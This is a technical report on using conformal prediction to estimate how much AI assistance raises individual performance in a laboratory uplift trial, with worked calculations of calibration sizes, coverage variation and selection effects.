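Coverage is exact only if the analyst knows the weights. Lei and Candès prove that errors in the weights reduce the guaranteed coverage by at most half their average absolute error, with the weights scaled to average 1. In the example, the target share of one half is given, but the share of graduates in the source population is estimated from the controls, only seven of whom had a degree. Across both arms, 22 of the 153 participants (14.4%) had a degree, compared with 9.2% of the controls. If 14.4% is the true share, the weights above correspond to a target group with 62% graduates instead of 50%. The guarantee for a 90% interval then falls by 12 points, to about 78%.

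The group-weighted method of Bhattacharyya and Barber uses only the target shares and the number of controls in each group, so it does not need to estimate the source population. Its interval is always finite, but its guaranteed coverage is lower by 0.5/7, or about 7 percentage points, which leaves 83%.

When the weights depend on more than a few characteristics, analysts usually have to estimate them with a statistical model. Barnatchez and colleagues note that exact guarantees in finite samples are then generally unattainable. Their method combines a model of how the groups differ with a model of the error scores. Its coverage approaches the target as the data grow, even if one of the two models is wrong. In their simulations, both this method and simple weighting came close to 90% coverage. On data based on the learning-mindset study, simple weighting did slightly better.

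The main concern is a target group for which some characteristics that affect both treatment and outcome are missing. Random assignment removes much of that difficulty, but the characteristics available for both the trial participants and the target group must still account for every systematic difference between the two groups' results.

Delbianco and Tohmé's localised intervals apply the same theory to a target group of people who resemble the newcomer. The guarantee holds for someone drawn at random from this group, so it still does not apply to one named person.

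### What weighting cannot repair

*KMM-CP* uses molecules to illustrate the first condition for weighting. Their properties depend on physical laws and stay the same under comparable conditions. Human performance is less stable. A graduate who answers an advertisement and one who intends to cause harm may have the same age, degree and test score but perform very differently.

Someone outside the trial would probably differ from the participants in motivation and resources. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and did not allow them to research the tasks outside their sessions. Someone determined to cause harm could work longer, or might give up sooner without pay. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, with materials supplied and everything set up, but could not ask anyone for help. A person outside the trial might have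 accomplices but no laboratory. These differences could make the true effect larger or smaller than the trial's estimate, and weighting by education or age would not correct for them. Barnatchez and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are untestable and that the method may fail if the groups differ in ways that nobody measured.

Recording more characteristics helps only if the trial included people with the same characteristics as the new person. The laboratory trial enrolled only novices, so for a trained technician the denominator of the weight is zero, and both the weight and the interval are infinite. An analyst could use a statistical model to extrapolate from novices, but the coverage guarantee would not apply.

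### A newer model is a different treatment

Weights change only how much each participant counts, not their outcomes. Y(1) in the laboratory trial is a person's result with the models of mid-2025, and a newer model would give the same person a different Y(1). *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* lists the relevant assumption, that the treatment has only one form. The trial only roughly satisfied this assumption because, besides GPT-5, participants received Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end.

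Newer models avoid some of the mistakes that held participants back, so old intervals for the effect may well be too low. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate worst-case risk from frontier models. They add that novices will probably get better at getting help from models, which would change Y(1) even if the model stayed the same.

If everyone does at least as well with the new model as with the old one, the lower end of the old interval remains valid, because no one's effect has shrunk. The upper end, which matters more for safety, does not remain valid. Even the lower end could become invalid if the new model refuses requests that the old one answered. The laboratory trial ran with safety classifiers switched off, so its results may overstate the help available from a public version that has them.

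Analysts can also treat each model as a separate treatment. *Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments* (2026) extends weighted conformal prediction to more than two treatments. This method would suit a trial that randomised people among several models, but it still needs results from people who used each model. Researchers could save money by recruiting only a new AI arm and reusing the old controls, whose Y(0) does not depend on the model. However, assignment to the two arms would then no longer be random, and any difference between the two sets of volunteers could be mistaken for an effect of the new model.

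## How many participants the guarantee needs

Conformal intervals keep their average coverage at any sample size, but in a very small trial they must include every possible result to do so. A somewhat larger trial gives finite intervals, but their coverage in that particular trial may be well below the average. There may also be too few people left to fit a useful prediction model.

### The smallest calibration set

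The cut-off for an interval is the k-th smallest error score among n people, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. If k is larger than n, no such score exists. A finite interval therefore needs

n ≥ 1/α − 1,

which is 9 people for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 39 for 97.5%. With fewer, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the cut-off is infinite and the guarantee holds trivially. On a task marked out of 100, eight controls would give every participant in the AI arm a 90% interval for Y(0) of 0 to 100.

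A 90% interval for a participant requires nine people from the other arm. For someone outside the trial, the interval is found by subtracting one arm's interval from the other's, and each of those is allowed only half the overall miss rate. 90% coverage therefore requires 19 people per arm, and 95% requires 39. Some uplift trials are too small to give even 90% intervals for participants in both arms. RAND's 2024 trial had 12 teams, so at most one arm could have had nine.

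At the minimum size, k equals n and the cut-off is the largest error score, so one unusual person determines the width of everyone's interval.

### Coverage varies from trial to trial

The 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a trial might have produced.

We can work out how far the coverage from one particular set may differ from that average by replacing each person's error score with its percentile in the population. If the scores are continuous, these percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The interval contains a new person's result when their error score is no larger than the cut-off, so the coverage equals the cut-off's percentile. This is the k-th smallest of the n percentiles in the set, so it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution with an average of k/(n + 1).

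The table, calculated here, applies this to 90% intervals.

| Calibration set, n | Distribution | Average coverage | Range in the middle 90% of trials | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Beta(9, 1) | 90.0% | 72% to 99% | 39% | 13% |
| 19 | Beta(18, 2) | 90.0% | 77% to 98% | 42% | 8% |
| 38 | Beta(36, 3) | 92.3% | 84% to 98% | 25% | 1% |
| 76 | Beta(70, 7) | 90.9% | 85% to 96% | 35% | 0.3% |

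Coverage looks unusually high with 38 people because of rounding. A 39th person would leave k at 36, and average coverage would fall to exactly 90%.

The chance that coverage falls below 90% does not disappear as the calibration set grows, but the shortfall gets smaller. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations with 100 people in which about 46% of calibration sets gave coverage below 90%, and about 10% gave less than 86%. By the Beta formula, it would take about 860 controls to be 95% sure that coverage lies between 88% and 92%.

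The variation also affects the intervals' width. Suppose prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The ideal 90% interval then extends 16.4 points either side of the prediction. With nine controls, the middle 90% of trials would give intervals extending from 11 to 28 points either side, and with 76 controls that range narrows to between 14 and 20 points.

All the intervals for one arm share a calibration set, so an unlucky set makes all of them too narrow. The usual guarantee does not limit how often this happens. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution of coverage across calibration sets, whereas the frequency of unfavourable sets depends on the lower tail.

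The Beta distribution describes coverage over an unlimited supply of new people. A trial's AI arm is finite, so the coverage observed in it has additional random variation, as *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out for test sets in general. A trial the size of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would have 76 controls for calibration and 77 people in the AI arm. If the prediction was made in advance and no error scores tie, random assignment alone determines the distribution of the number of misses. On average, 7 of the 77 intervals would miss, but there is a 40% chance of at least 8 misses and about a 5% chance of at least 14.

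Ties are common with coarse outcomes such as the trial's ordered steps. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that, with ties, the chance of reaching any given level of coverage is at least as high as the Beta distribution implies.

### Guaranteeing a minimum coverage

An analyst who wants more than an average guarantee can choose a larger k. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose fixing a minimum acceptable coverage and a level of confidence, then using the Beta distribution to find the smallest k that satisfies both. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) develops a similar correction for yes-or-no predictions. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) traces the idea to work on "tolerance limits" in the 1940s, long before conformal prediction.

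Suppose an analyst wants to be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90%. This requires at least 29 people, because with n people the chance of falling short is 0.9ⁿ even when the largest error score is the cut-off. With 38 people, the analyst has to use the largest error score, whereas the ordinary method uses the third largest. With 76, the analyst uses the fourth largest instead of the seventh. In the bell-curve example, this widens a typical interval from about 17 points either side to about 19, which seems a modest increase for a much stronger statement.

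At this size, the exact Beta calculation gives a tighter limit on the miss rate than the simpler bound that Bian and Barber quote. That bound adds √(log(1/δ) / (2n)) to the miss rate, where δ is the accepted chance of falling short. With 76 people and δ = 0.05, it limits the miss rate of an ordinary 90% interval to 24%, while the Beta calculation limits it to 15%.

Zwart's guarantee applies only to coverage. Zwart estimates other quantities, such as how often a prediction is definite enough to act on, from a separate group of people whose results are not used to set the cut-off. Few uplift trials would have enough participants to set aside such a group.

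### A budget for 153 people

Calibration also leaves fewer participants for fitting the model. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* that a small training set tends to produce a poor model and wide intervals, while a small calibration set makes the results highly variable.

The exact nested method calibrates twice to predict the effect on someone outside the trial, and it uses up participants quickly. Lei and Candès ran it with α = γ = 0.025 to get 95% coverage. Suppose an analyst used the same settings on a trial with 77 people in the AI arm and 76 in the control arm.

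An even split leaves about 38 people per arm in the first group, one fewer than the 39 needed for calibration at a miss rate of 0.025. The intervals are therefore infinite even if nobody is set aside to fit a model.

The trial is just large enough if the analyst splits the participants unevenly, putting 39 people from each arm in the first group and using all 78 for calibration. Of the 75 people in the second group, 39 calibrate the final interval and 36 are available to fit the model that predicts its ends. The predictions in the first group would have to come from outside the trial, for example from a pilot. Each of the three cut-offs would also be the largest error score in its set.

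The table shows the same calculation for other intervals. "Left for fitting" is the number of people who remain after the smallest possible calibration sets are set aside, out of 76 controls in the first two rows and 153 participants in the rest.

| Interval | Target coverage | Smallest calibration sets | Left for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant in the AI arm | 90% | 9 controls | 67 |
| Participant in the AI arm | 95% | 19 controls | 57 |
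| Outsider, subtraction | 90% | 19 per arm | 115 |
| Outsider, subtraction | 95% | 39 per arm | 75 |
| Outsider, exact nested | 90% | 19 per arm, then 19 more | 96 |
| Outsider, exact nested | 95% | 39 per arm, then 39 more | 36 |

If the analyst also followed the advice to use 75% of the data for training at each stage, the last row would require 3 × 156 = 468 people. Dropouts and people who ignore their assignment would raise that number.

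Separate intervals for different kinds of people require even more participants, because each kind needs its own calibration set. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues make this point about engineering data, where a large dataset may contain few examples from any one region. The seven graduates in the laboratory trial's control arm are too few for a separate 90% interval.

### Using everyone for both fitting and calibration

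Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the participants and keeps the 90% guarantee, but the Beta distribution no longer describes how coverage varies between trials. Bian and Barber prove that, without further assumptions, coverage could be full in about nine trials out of ten and almost zero in the rest.

Their proof uses a deliberately awkward fitting method and at least one characteristic that varies continuously. With a 10% miss rate, the formula in their theorem also gives no information about trials with fewer than about 38,000 people. The proof therefore does not show that such failures are likely in an uplift trial, but it does mean the analyst has no guarantee against them. In their simulations, coverage varied widely when the fitted model was unstable, meaning that small changes in the data greatly changed its predictions. A simple model is less prone to this. *Conformal prediction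 for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) offers a practical way to measure this variation, by finding the calibration set size at which the split method's coverage would vary as much.

The jackknife+ of Barber and colleagues requires fewer fits. For a participant in the AI arm, it works as follows:

1. Leave out one control, fit the model to the others, and record its error for the person left out. Repeat for every control.
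2. Use each of the n models to predict the participant's Y(0). Subtract that model's recorded error to get a lower value, and add it to get an upper value.
3. Take the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest lower value and the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest upper value as the ends of the interval. The first pair of half-brackets means rounding down.

In the invented trial with nineteen controls, the model predicts the average score of the people used to fit it. The second smallest lower value is 13 and the eighteenth smallest upper value is 67.4, so the interval for Y(0) is [13, 67.4]. This is almost the same as the full conformal interval of [13, 67].

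However, the jackknife+ guarantees only 1 − 2α, or 80% here. Barber and colleagues show that the factor of 2 is unavoidable without further assumptions, although coverage is usually close to 1 − α in practice. An analyst who needs a 90% guarantee could set α to 0.05, which widens the interval to [4.1, 71]. The analyst could also use Barber and colleagues' jackknife-minmax method, which guarantees 1 − α. It adds the k-th smallest recorded error to the highest of the n predictions and subtracts it from the lowest.

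| Method | Fits for one participant | Guaranteed coverage at α = 0.1 | Interval for Y(0) in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, prediction made in advance | 0 | 90% | [14, 66] |
| Full conformal | 101 | 90% | [13, 67] |
| Jackknife+ | 19 | 80% | [13, 67.4] |
| Jackknife-minmax | 19 | 90% | [10.8, 67.4] |

Barber and colleagues consider jackknife-minmax generally too conservative. It widens the intervals only slightly here, because leaving one person out hardly changes an average. With a more sensitive model, the highest and lowest predictions would be further apart, and the intervals would be wider.

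The older jackknife, which puts a single margin around one prediction, has no such guarantee. In simulations by Barber and colleagues, its coverage was extremely poor when a regression had nearly as many characteristics as people. That could easily happen in an uplift trial with a long baseline survey.

The CV+ method saves more computing by leaving out groups of people instead of individuals. With 76 controls in four groups of 19, it guarantees at least 72.5% coverage at α = 0.1. Bian and Barber also prove an upper limit on its miss rate in a single trial, but with groups this small and 90% confidence, that limit is 82%, too high to be useful.

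Cross-conformal prediction, a close relative of CV+, ranks the participant's error against each left-out group in turn and combines the ranks. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the error score is the distance from the prediction, the result always lies inside the CV+ interval, and they note that the two are often identical. Exact guarantees are difficult because each group is used for both fitting and calibration, which makes the groups' results depend on one another. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) proves that coverage reaches the target as the data grow, under mild assumptions. *Aggregation in conformal e-classification* (2026) studies a version that uses e-values, an alternative to P-values, and keeps its guarantee when the groups' results are combined.

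For most uplift trials, full conformal prediction with a simple model looks like the best of these methods, because it has the full guarantee and uses every control participant. In the laboratory trial, where each arm has more than 39 people, applying it to each arm and subtracting the resulting intervals would also give finite 95% intervals for people outside the trial.

### Many answers from a few people

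Giving each participant many tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten participants from outside science, does not make up for a shortage of participants under the usual conformal guarantee. Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) point out in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* that such data are not exchangeable, so the guarantee fails.

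Treating repeated answers from the same person as separate observations can push true coverage well below the target. Suppose, as an extreme case, that ten people answer 100 questions each, and that each person has the same error score on every question but a different score from everyone else. An analyst who wants 99% coverage and counts these as 1,000 separate observations would use the 991st smallest error score, which belongs to the person with the largest errors. A newcomer has a one in eleven chance of making larger errors than all ten, so true coverage is about 91%. Asking each person more questions would not improve it.

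Picking one answer at random from each person restores exchangeability but discards most of the data. When a guarantee is needed, Dunn and colleagues recommend repeating the selection and combining the results. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all the answers but give each person the same total weight. With K people in the calibration set, each person's answers share a weight of 1/(K + 1), and the remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite error score that stands in for the new person. This guarantees coverage of 1 − α for one answer from that person.

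The interval is finite only if K ≥ 1/α − 1. This is the same rule as before, except that K is the number of people instead of answers. Ten people are enough for a 90% interval but not a 95% one. Even at 90%, the cut-off has to include at least 99% of the weighted answers (0.9 × 11/10). If the analyst sets aside one of the ten people to fit a model, the cut-off has to include all the weighted answers.

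The method assumes that both the people and each person's answers are exchangeable. The second assumption is doubtful for Zhang and colleagues' ten participants, who may have improved with practice. They also worked on whichever set of questions had the fewest completed tasks at the time, so the mix of questions could have changed during the study.

Because all ten participants worked both with and without AI, an analyst could also take the difference between each person's two averages. An ordinary conformal interval calibrated on these differences would predict a new participant's difference in a similar study. It would need no assumption about how Y(1) and Y(0) vary together, because each difference compares a person with themselves. But a 90% interval would have to use the largest of the ten error scores, and the differences would include noise from comparing different questions.

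*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use a few answers from the newcomer to predict their next one. The method uses half of these answers to adjust the prediction to the person and adds the rest to the calibration set. To make the newcomer comparable with the others, it picks one earlier participant at random, removes them from the calibration set, and treats the newcomer as if they were going to answer as many questions as that participant did. Using the newcomer's answers can improve the prediction but barely reduces the number of participants required. With ten earlier participants who answered 100 questions each, and ten answers from the newcomer, 9.5% of the weight would still be at infinity, so a 90% interval would be finite but a 95% interval would not.

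The laboratory trial's five tasks vary so much in difficulty that one person's results across them are not exchangeable, so the analyst should calibrate each task separately. Each 90% interval is then valid on its own, but the chance that all five of a person's intervals contain the true values could be as low as 50%.

When a trial randomises teams, the number of teams matters in the same way. Wang, Li and Yu (2024), in *Conformal causal inference for cluster randomized trials*, adapt the methods of Lei and Candès to medical trials that assign whole clinics or practices to a treatment. For 90% intervals, they advise at least 10 clusters per arm for calibration and preferably another 20 in total for fitting models. They say that with only 20 clusters in total, the split method cannot give informative intervals, but full conformal prediction or the jackknife+ can.

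In their simulations, coverage held up with 30 clusters, though the intervals were wider than with 100. Adding a machine-learning method to a simple regression shortened the intervals by 8% to 47%. This gain may not carry over to small trials of individuals, because each simulated cluster contained 10 to 50 people, which gave the models much more data to learn from than 30 people working alone would provide.

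## Binary outcomes, rare successes and the danger of picking out individuals

Most of the examples so far have used scores out of 100, but the main outcome of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was whether a person completed the core sequence. For a yes-or-no outcome, a conformal method gives a set of possible results instead of a range. If completion is coded as 1 and failure as 0, the set is usually {0}, {1} or {0, 1}.

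### Nine completions and nine apparent effects

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm and five of the 76 controls completed the core sequence. Most people failed, so the obvious prediction is failure for everyone. The error score is then 0 for people who failed and 1 for people who completed the sequence.

For someone in the AI arm, the cut-off for a 90% set is the 70th smallest error score among the 76 controls. The 71 controls who failed all have an error score of 0, so the cut-off is 0 and the set for Y(0) contains only failure. For a control, the cut-off is the 71st smallest score among the 77 people in the AI arm. Of those, 73 failed, so the set for Y(1) also contains only failure. The table shows the resulting effects, calculated here from the published counts.

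| Participants | Number | Recorded result | 90% set for the missing result | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arm, completed | 4 | 1 | {0} | +1 |
| AI arm, failed | 73 | 0 | {0} | 0 |
| Control arm, completed | 5 | 1 | {0} | −1 |
| Control arm, failed | 71 | 0 | {0} | 0 |

Taken literally, the intervals imply that AI caused all four completions in its own arm and would have prevented all five in the other. The trial supports neither claim. When fewer than about a tenth of people succeed in one arm, the 90% prediction set for that arm's outcome excludes success. Anyone who succeeds in the other arm then gets an estimated effect of +1 or −1, depending only on which arm they were in.

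If AI made no difference to anyone, the nine people would have completed the sequence in either arm, and all nine of their sets would be wrong. The other 144 sets would be right, so overall coverage would be 94%, comfortably above the target. If instead nobody could have completed the sequence in both arms, the nine sets would be right, and about nine of the people who failed would have wrong sets. The guarantee holds in both cases because it averages over all participants, and it does not apply to a group chosen because they succeeded.

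The definite answers are also sensitive to the coverage target. At a 95% target, the cut-off for Y(0) is the 74th smallest error score, which is 1, so the prediction set becomes {0, 1}. The effect for the four people who completed the sequence with AI is then 0 or +1, which already follows from their success.

For someone outside the trial, an analyst can choose between two valid prediction sets that seem to contradict each other. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, work out which sets are valid when a very large trial has established both success rates. If the rates were exactly those observed, the bounds on the shares of people helped and hindered mean that {−1, 0}, which excludes any benefit, would miss at most 5.2% of effects, and {0, 1}, which excludes any harm, would miss at most 6.6%, so both are valid 90% sets. The set {0} is not, because it could miss 11.8%.

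A prediction set can also contain only 0 when the average effect is important. In a simulated trial of 50,000 people by Zhang and Richardson, a treatment cured 3%, hurt 1% and did nothing for the other 96%. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect ran from 1.7 to 2.2 percentage points, yet {0} was a valid 95% prediction set for an individual. An AI model with the same effects would produce about 20 extra successes per 1,000 people, and a report containing only the prediction set would omit them.

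### Recalibrating for the people who were picked

The same problem has been found in drug screening. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis in which the prediction sets had a miss rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the sets containing only "active" were wrong. The compounds picked out as promising were no longer exchangeable with the calibration set.

Jin and Ren restore it by calibrating only on comparable people:

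1. Write down the rule for picking people.
2. For each person in the calibration set, imagine that they swap places with the person who was picked, and check whether the rule would still pick whoever is in that place.
3. Keep the people who pass this check. They form the reference set.
4. Compute the interval from the reference set's error scores in the usual way.

The resulting interval has at least 1 − α coverage for a person the rule picks. The rule can be complicated, as long as it does not depend on the order of the calibration set.

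If an analyst picks the ten people in the AI arm with the highest pre-test scores, the reference set consists of the controls who scored above the eleventh-highest scorer in that arm. In a trial with 76 controls, that would be about ten people, barely more than the nine needed for a 90% interval.

This method cannot be used for people picked because they completed the core sequence with AI. The second step requires knowing whether a control would have been picked in the same position, which depends on whether that control would have completed the sequence with AI. That outcome is the control's Y(1), which would still be missing in a trial with thousands of completions. Even if every control's Y(1) were known, only about four of the 76 would be likely to qualify, which is too few for a definite 90% answer.

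Later work relaxes other restrictions but not this one. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) covers people who arrive one at a time, where the decision to examine someone may depend on the order of earlier results. The method reorders the whole dataset many times and keeps the orderings that lead to the same decision. It returned infinitely long intervals less often than an earlier method for such data. But the analyst still has to apply the selection rule to the reordered data, which is impossible if the rule uses a result that the controls do not have.

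Recalibration does work for predicting a single potential outcome. Suppose a developer screens applicants for access to a model and looks more closely at those whose predicted interval for Y(1) lies above a dangerous score. Everyone in the AI arm has a recorded Y(1), and the developer can use their characteristics to check whether the same rule would have picked them. Jin and Ren provide a version of recalibration for this kind of selection. The recalibrated interval shows what an applicant might achieve with the model, but not how much of that the model contributed.

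The nearest remedy for the core sequence is to calibrate separately for each possible result. This is a form of Mondrian conformal prediction, an older method that divides people into categories and calibrates within each. It would guarantee that at least 90% of people in the AI arm who would have completed the sequence without AI have a set that includes completion. But only five controls completed the sequence, and the analyst would need nine to be able to leave completion out of anyone's set. Every set for Y(0) therefore becomes {0, 1}, and the four apparent effects of +1 disappear.

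### Limiting the share of false picks

Another approach is to list the people judged to have benefited and limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of people listed by mistake. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) shows how to do this in randomised experiments, whatever the relationship between Y(1) and Y(0).

In the simplest version, each person in the AI arm gets a P-value based on how many controls did at least as well:

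P = (1 + number of controls who did at least as well) / (number of controls + 1).

P is (1 + 5)/77 = 0.078 for the four people in the AI arm who completed the core sequence, and 1 for everyone else in that arm. The analyst then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many people at once. With m people and a permitted false share of q, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest P-value is at most kq/m, and lists the people with the k smallest P-values.

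The procedure would list the four only if 0.078 ≤ 4q/77, which requires q to be at least 1.5. Because q is a share, it cannot exceed 1, so the procedure cannot list them at any setting. For cell culture, the 53 successes in the AI arm have a P-value of 43/77, and the procedure would list them only if the analyst accepted a list on which up to 81% of the names could be mistakes.

In a large trial without useful information about participants, the procedure lists the AI arm's successes only if the control arm's success rate is at most q times the AI arm's. The control rate divided by the AI rate is the largest possible share of those successes that would have happened without AI. If at most a fifth of the listed names may be wrong (q = 0.2), AI has to make people at least five times as likely to succeed.

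Good predictors can improve on this, but learning them takes data. The same paper analyses a version of the learning-mindset data, using 5,000 students to train its models and nearly 1,000 to calibrate them. It then identifies students with positive effects among 256 controls, and the evidence is strongest in schools with moderate achievement. *Interactive identification of individuals with positive treatment effect while controlling false discoveries* (2021) gives an algorithm for the same task in experiments where each person's assignment is an independent coin flip.

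Trials are often too small to train such models, as Liu, Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data*. They train on data from outside the trial and keep the trial's own data for calibration. For uplift, the outside data might come from a pilot or an earlier trial of the same task. However, their method tests whether the average effect is positive for people with a given set of characteristics, so a person it selects may not have benefited personally.

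### When success and failure are both common

Cell culture had enough successes to avoid the core sequence's problem. In the control arm, 42 people succeeded and 34 failed. A 90% set can exclude an outcome only if at most six of the 76 controls had it, so the set for Y(0) is {0, 1}. Someone who succeeded with AI has an effect of 0 or +1, and someone who failed with it has an effect of −1 or 0.

These answers are correct but add nothing to the person's recorded result. For someone outside the trial, the set is {−1, 0, 1}. Zhang and Richardson prove that, without further information or assumptions, no smaller interval is valid when both success rates lie between α and 1 − α, however many people take part.

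That information would have to predict success very well. Nonverbal reasoning, the trial's best predictor, had an odds ratio of 1.95 per standard deviation among controls. If someone with an average score had a 55% chance of success, a person would need to score about three standard deviations higher to have a 90% chance, and only about one person in 700 scores that high.

A weaker predictor can still produce definite answers, because marginal coverage lets the analyst make up for errors in one group with caution in another. In a hypothetical trial, 30 of the 40 controls who did well on a pre-test succeeded at the task, as did 36 of the 80 who did badly. Earlier data had given the researchers the correct success rates, 75% and 45%. A common error score for such data is 1 minus the estimated probability of the result that occurred.

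| Pre-test | Result | Controls | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Success | 30 | 0.25 |
| Weak | Failure | 44 | 0.45 |
| Weak | Success | 36 | 0.55 |
| Strong | Failure | 10 | 0.75 |

The cut-off for a 90% set is the 109th smallest of the 120 error scores, which is 0.55. Someone with a weak pre-test gets {0, 1}, and someone with a strong one gets {1}. The set {1} is wrong for a quarter of the people who receive it. Overall coverage is still about 92%, because everyone else gets {0, 1}, which cannot be wrong. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) shows the same pattern in two-category classification, where the error rate was acceptable overall but far too high among the cases given a single answer.

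### What ordered steps recover

The trial's ordered scale for cell culture runs from 0 to 5, where step 3 is the intermediate milestone and step 5 is success. The published percentages give the following counts.

| Furthest step reached | AI arm (of 77) | Control arm (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 19 (24.7%) | 27 (35.5%) |
| 3 or 4 | 5 (6.5%) | 7 (9.2%) |
| 5 | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

A 90% interval for Y(0) can leave out at most six controls. It must include step 5, where 42 of them finished, and extend down to step 2 or lower, because 27 finished at or below step 2. The narrowest possible interval therefore runs from 2 to 5, and it would be wider if more than six controls finished at step 0 or 1. The next table compares this narrowest interval with the pass/fail results.

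| Furthest step with AI | Effect on passing | Effect in steps, best case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 or +1 | 0 to +3 |
| 4 | −1 or 0 | −1 to +2 |
| 3 | −1 or 0 | −2 to +1 |
| 2 | −1 or 0 | −3 to 0 |

The steps are most useful for people who failed. On the pass/fail scale, AI cannot have helped someone who failed with it, but on the ordered scale it may have helped a person who stopped at step 4 get two steps further. For people who succeeded, the steps indicate only how large the benefit might have been. None of these intervals could lie above zero, because more than a tenth of the controls reached the top of the scale and nobody can score higher. In the best case, people who stopped at step 0 or 1 with AI would get intervals entirely below zero, and an analyst who singled them out as harmed would repeat the mistake from the core sequence.

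The scale recovers so little because most people either finished or stopped early, and only 12 of 153 were at step 3 or 4. A scale with more distinctions near the end, or with no fixed maximum, would be more informative.

RNA quantification was harder, so fewer people reached the top of its scale. Five controls reached step 5 and two stopped at step 4. If the analyst decides in advance to report only an upper limit for Y(0), the 90% limit is the 70th smallest control result, which is step 4. All eight people in the AI arm who succeeded would then appear to have gained at least one step. But they are again a small group chosen for their success, so the average guarantee does not apply to them.

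### Time to success, cut off at the end of the trial

Time to success can distinguish between people who all reached the top of the scale. Hong and colleagues followed cell culture for about 53 days, and 34 of the 76 controls had not succeeded by the end. Their times are censored, so we know only that they would have taken longer, if they had succeeded at all. With times capped at the end of the trial, the average was 39.3 days without AI and 33.3 with it, a six-day advantage for the AI arm.

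Conformal methods for survival times can handle this by giving only a lower limit. A capped time is never longer than the true time, so any valid lower limit for the capped time is also valid for the true one. With 76 controls, the 90% lower limit is the seventh-shortest time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this is 18 days. The interval for someone who succeeded in 12 days with AI then starts at 6 days saved, and the interval for someone who took 25 days starts at 7 days lost. Neither interval has an upper limit, because the person might never have succeeded without AI.

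An upper limit would need at least 70 of the 76 controls to succeed before the trial ended. Even in micropipetting, the easiest task, only 59 did. Extending the trial would help only if most of the remaining controls eventually succeeded.

Selecting the fastest people causes the same problem as selecting those who completed the core sequence. Even if AI made no difference to anyone, some people in the AI arm would be faster than the seventh-fastest control, and the interval would wrongly indicate that AI had saved them time.

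Capping also assumes that researchers followed everyone until the end, so the analysis must handle people who left early separately. The cut-offs differ between tasks because researchers released the tasks on different dates. Participants had about 44 days for cloning, 39 for virus production and 23 for RNA quantification, so intervals in days are not comparable across tasks.

### Why no method can cover every kind of person

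Conditional coverage means that an interval contains the person's true uplift at least 90% of the time for each kind of person, instead of only on average. It would remove much of the danger of picking out individuals, at least when they are picked by their characteristics.

Informative intervals cannot have this guarantee without assumptions about the data, a limit that Lei and Candès acknowledge. Suppose that people with one exact combination of age, test scores and experience, together with everyone very close to them, make up one in 10,000 of the population. A trial of 153 people has a 98.5% chance of including none of them. If a second population were identical except that everyone in this small group scored 97, trials in the two populations would almost always produce the same data and therefore the same interval for someone in the group.

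In the second population, a 90% guarantee for this group requires the interval to contain 97 in at least 90% of trials. In the first population, it must then contain 97 in at least 88.5% of trials, whatever those people actually score. The same argument applies to 3, 50 or any other score, so a method with a guarantee for every kind of person would have to include almost every possible score almost every time. Assuming that similar people get similar results would rule out the second population, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

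An analyst can get a guarantee for a few broad groups by fixing the groups in advance and calibrating within each. The next table, calculated for this report, uses the control arm of the laboratory trial. The calculation assumes that the prediction was made in advance, that the outcome is continuous, and that each group is a random sample of people of that kind.

| Group | Controls | Error score that sets a 90% interval | Chance that the group's coverage is below 80% |
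|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76 | 7th largest | 0.3% |
| At least a year of college, no degree | 49 | 5th largest | 2% |
| Female | 42 | 4th largest | 2% |
| Male | 31 | 3rd largest | 4% |
| High school diploma only | 11 | Largest | 9% |
| Bachelor's or master's degree | 7 | None: interval includes everything | 0% |

Dividing the controls by sex makes low coverage several times more likely, but the intervals remain usable. Dividing them by education makes the intervals for people with only a high school diploma depend on a single control. Using both characteristics would make the groups even smaller. The benefit may also be modest, because separate calibration narrows the intervals only for groups whose results are easier to predict than average.

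Calibrating each group separately would also expose the problem in the invented trial with 120 controls. Of the 40 controls with strong pre-tests, only 30 succeeded, but a 90% set has to cover the results of at least 37. The set for that group must therefore include both outcomes, {0, 1}, which replaces the definite predictions of success that were wrong a quarter of the time.

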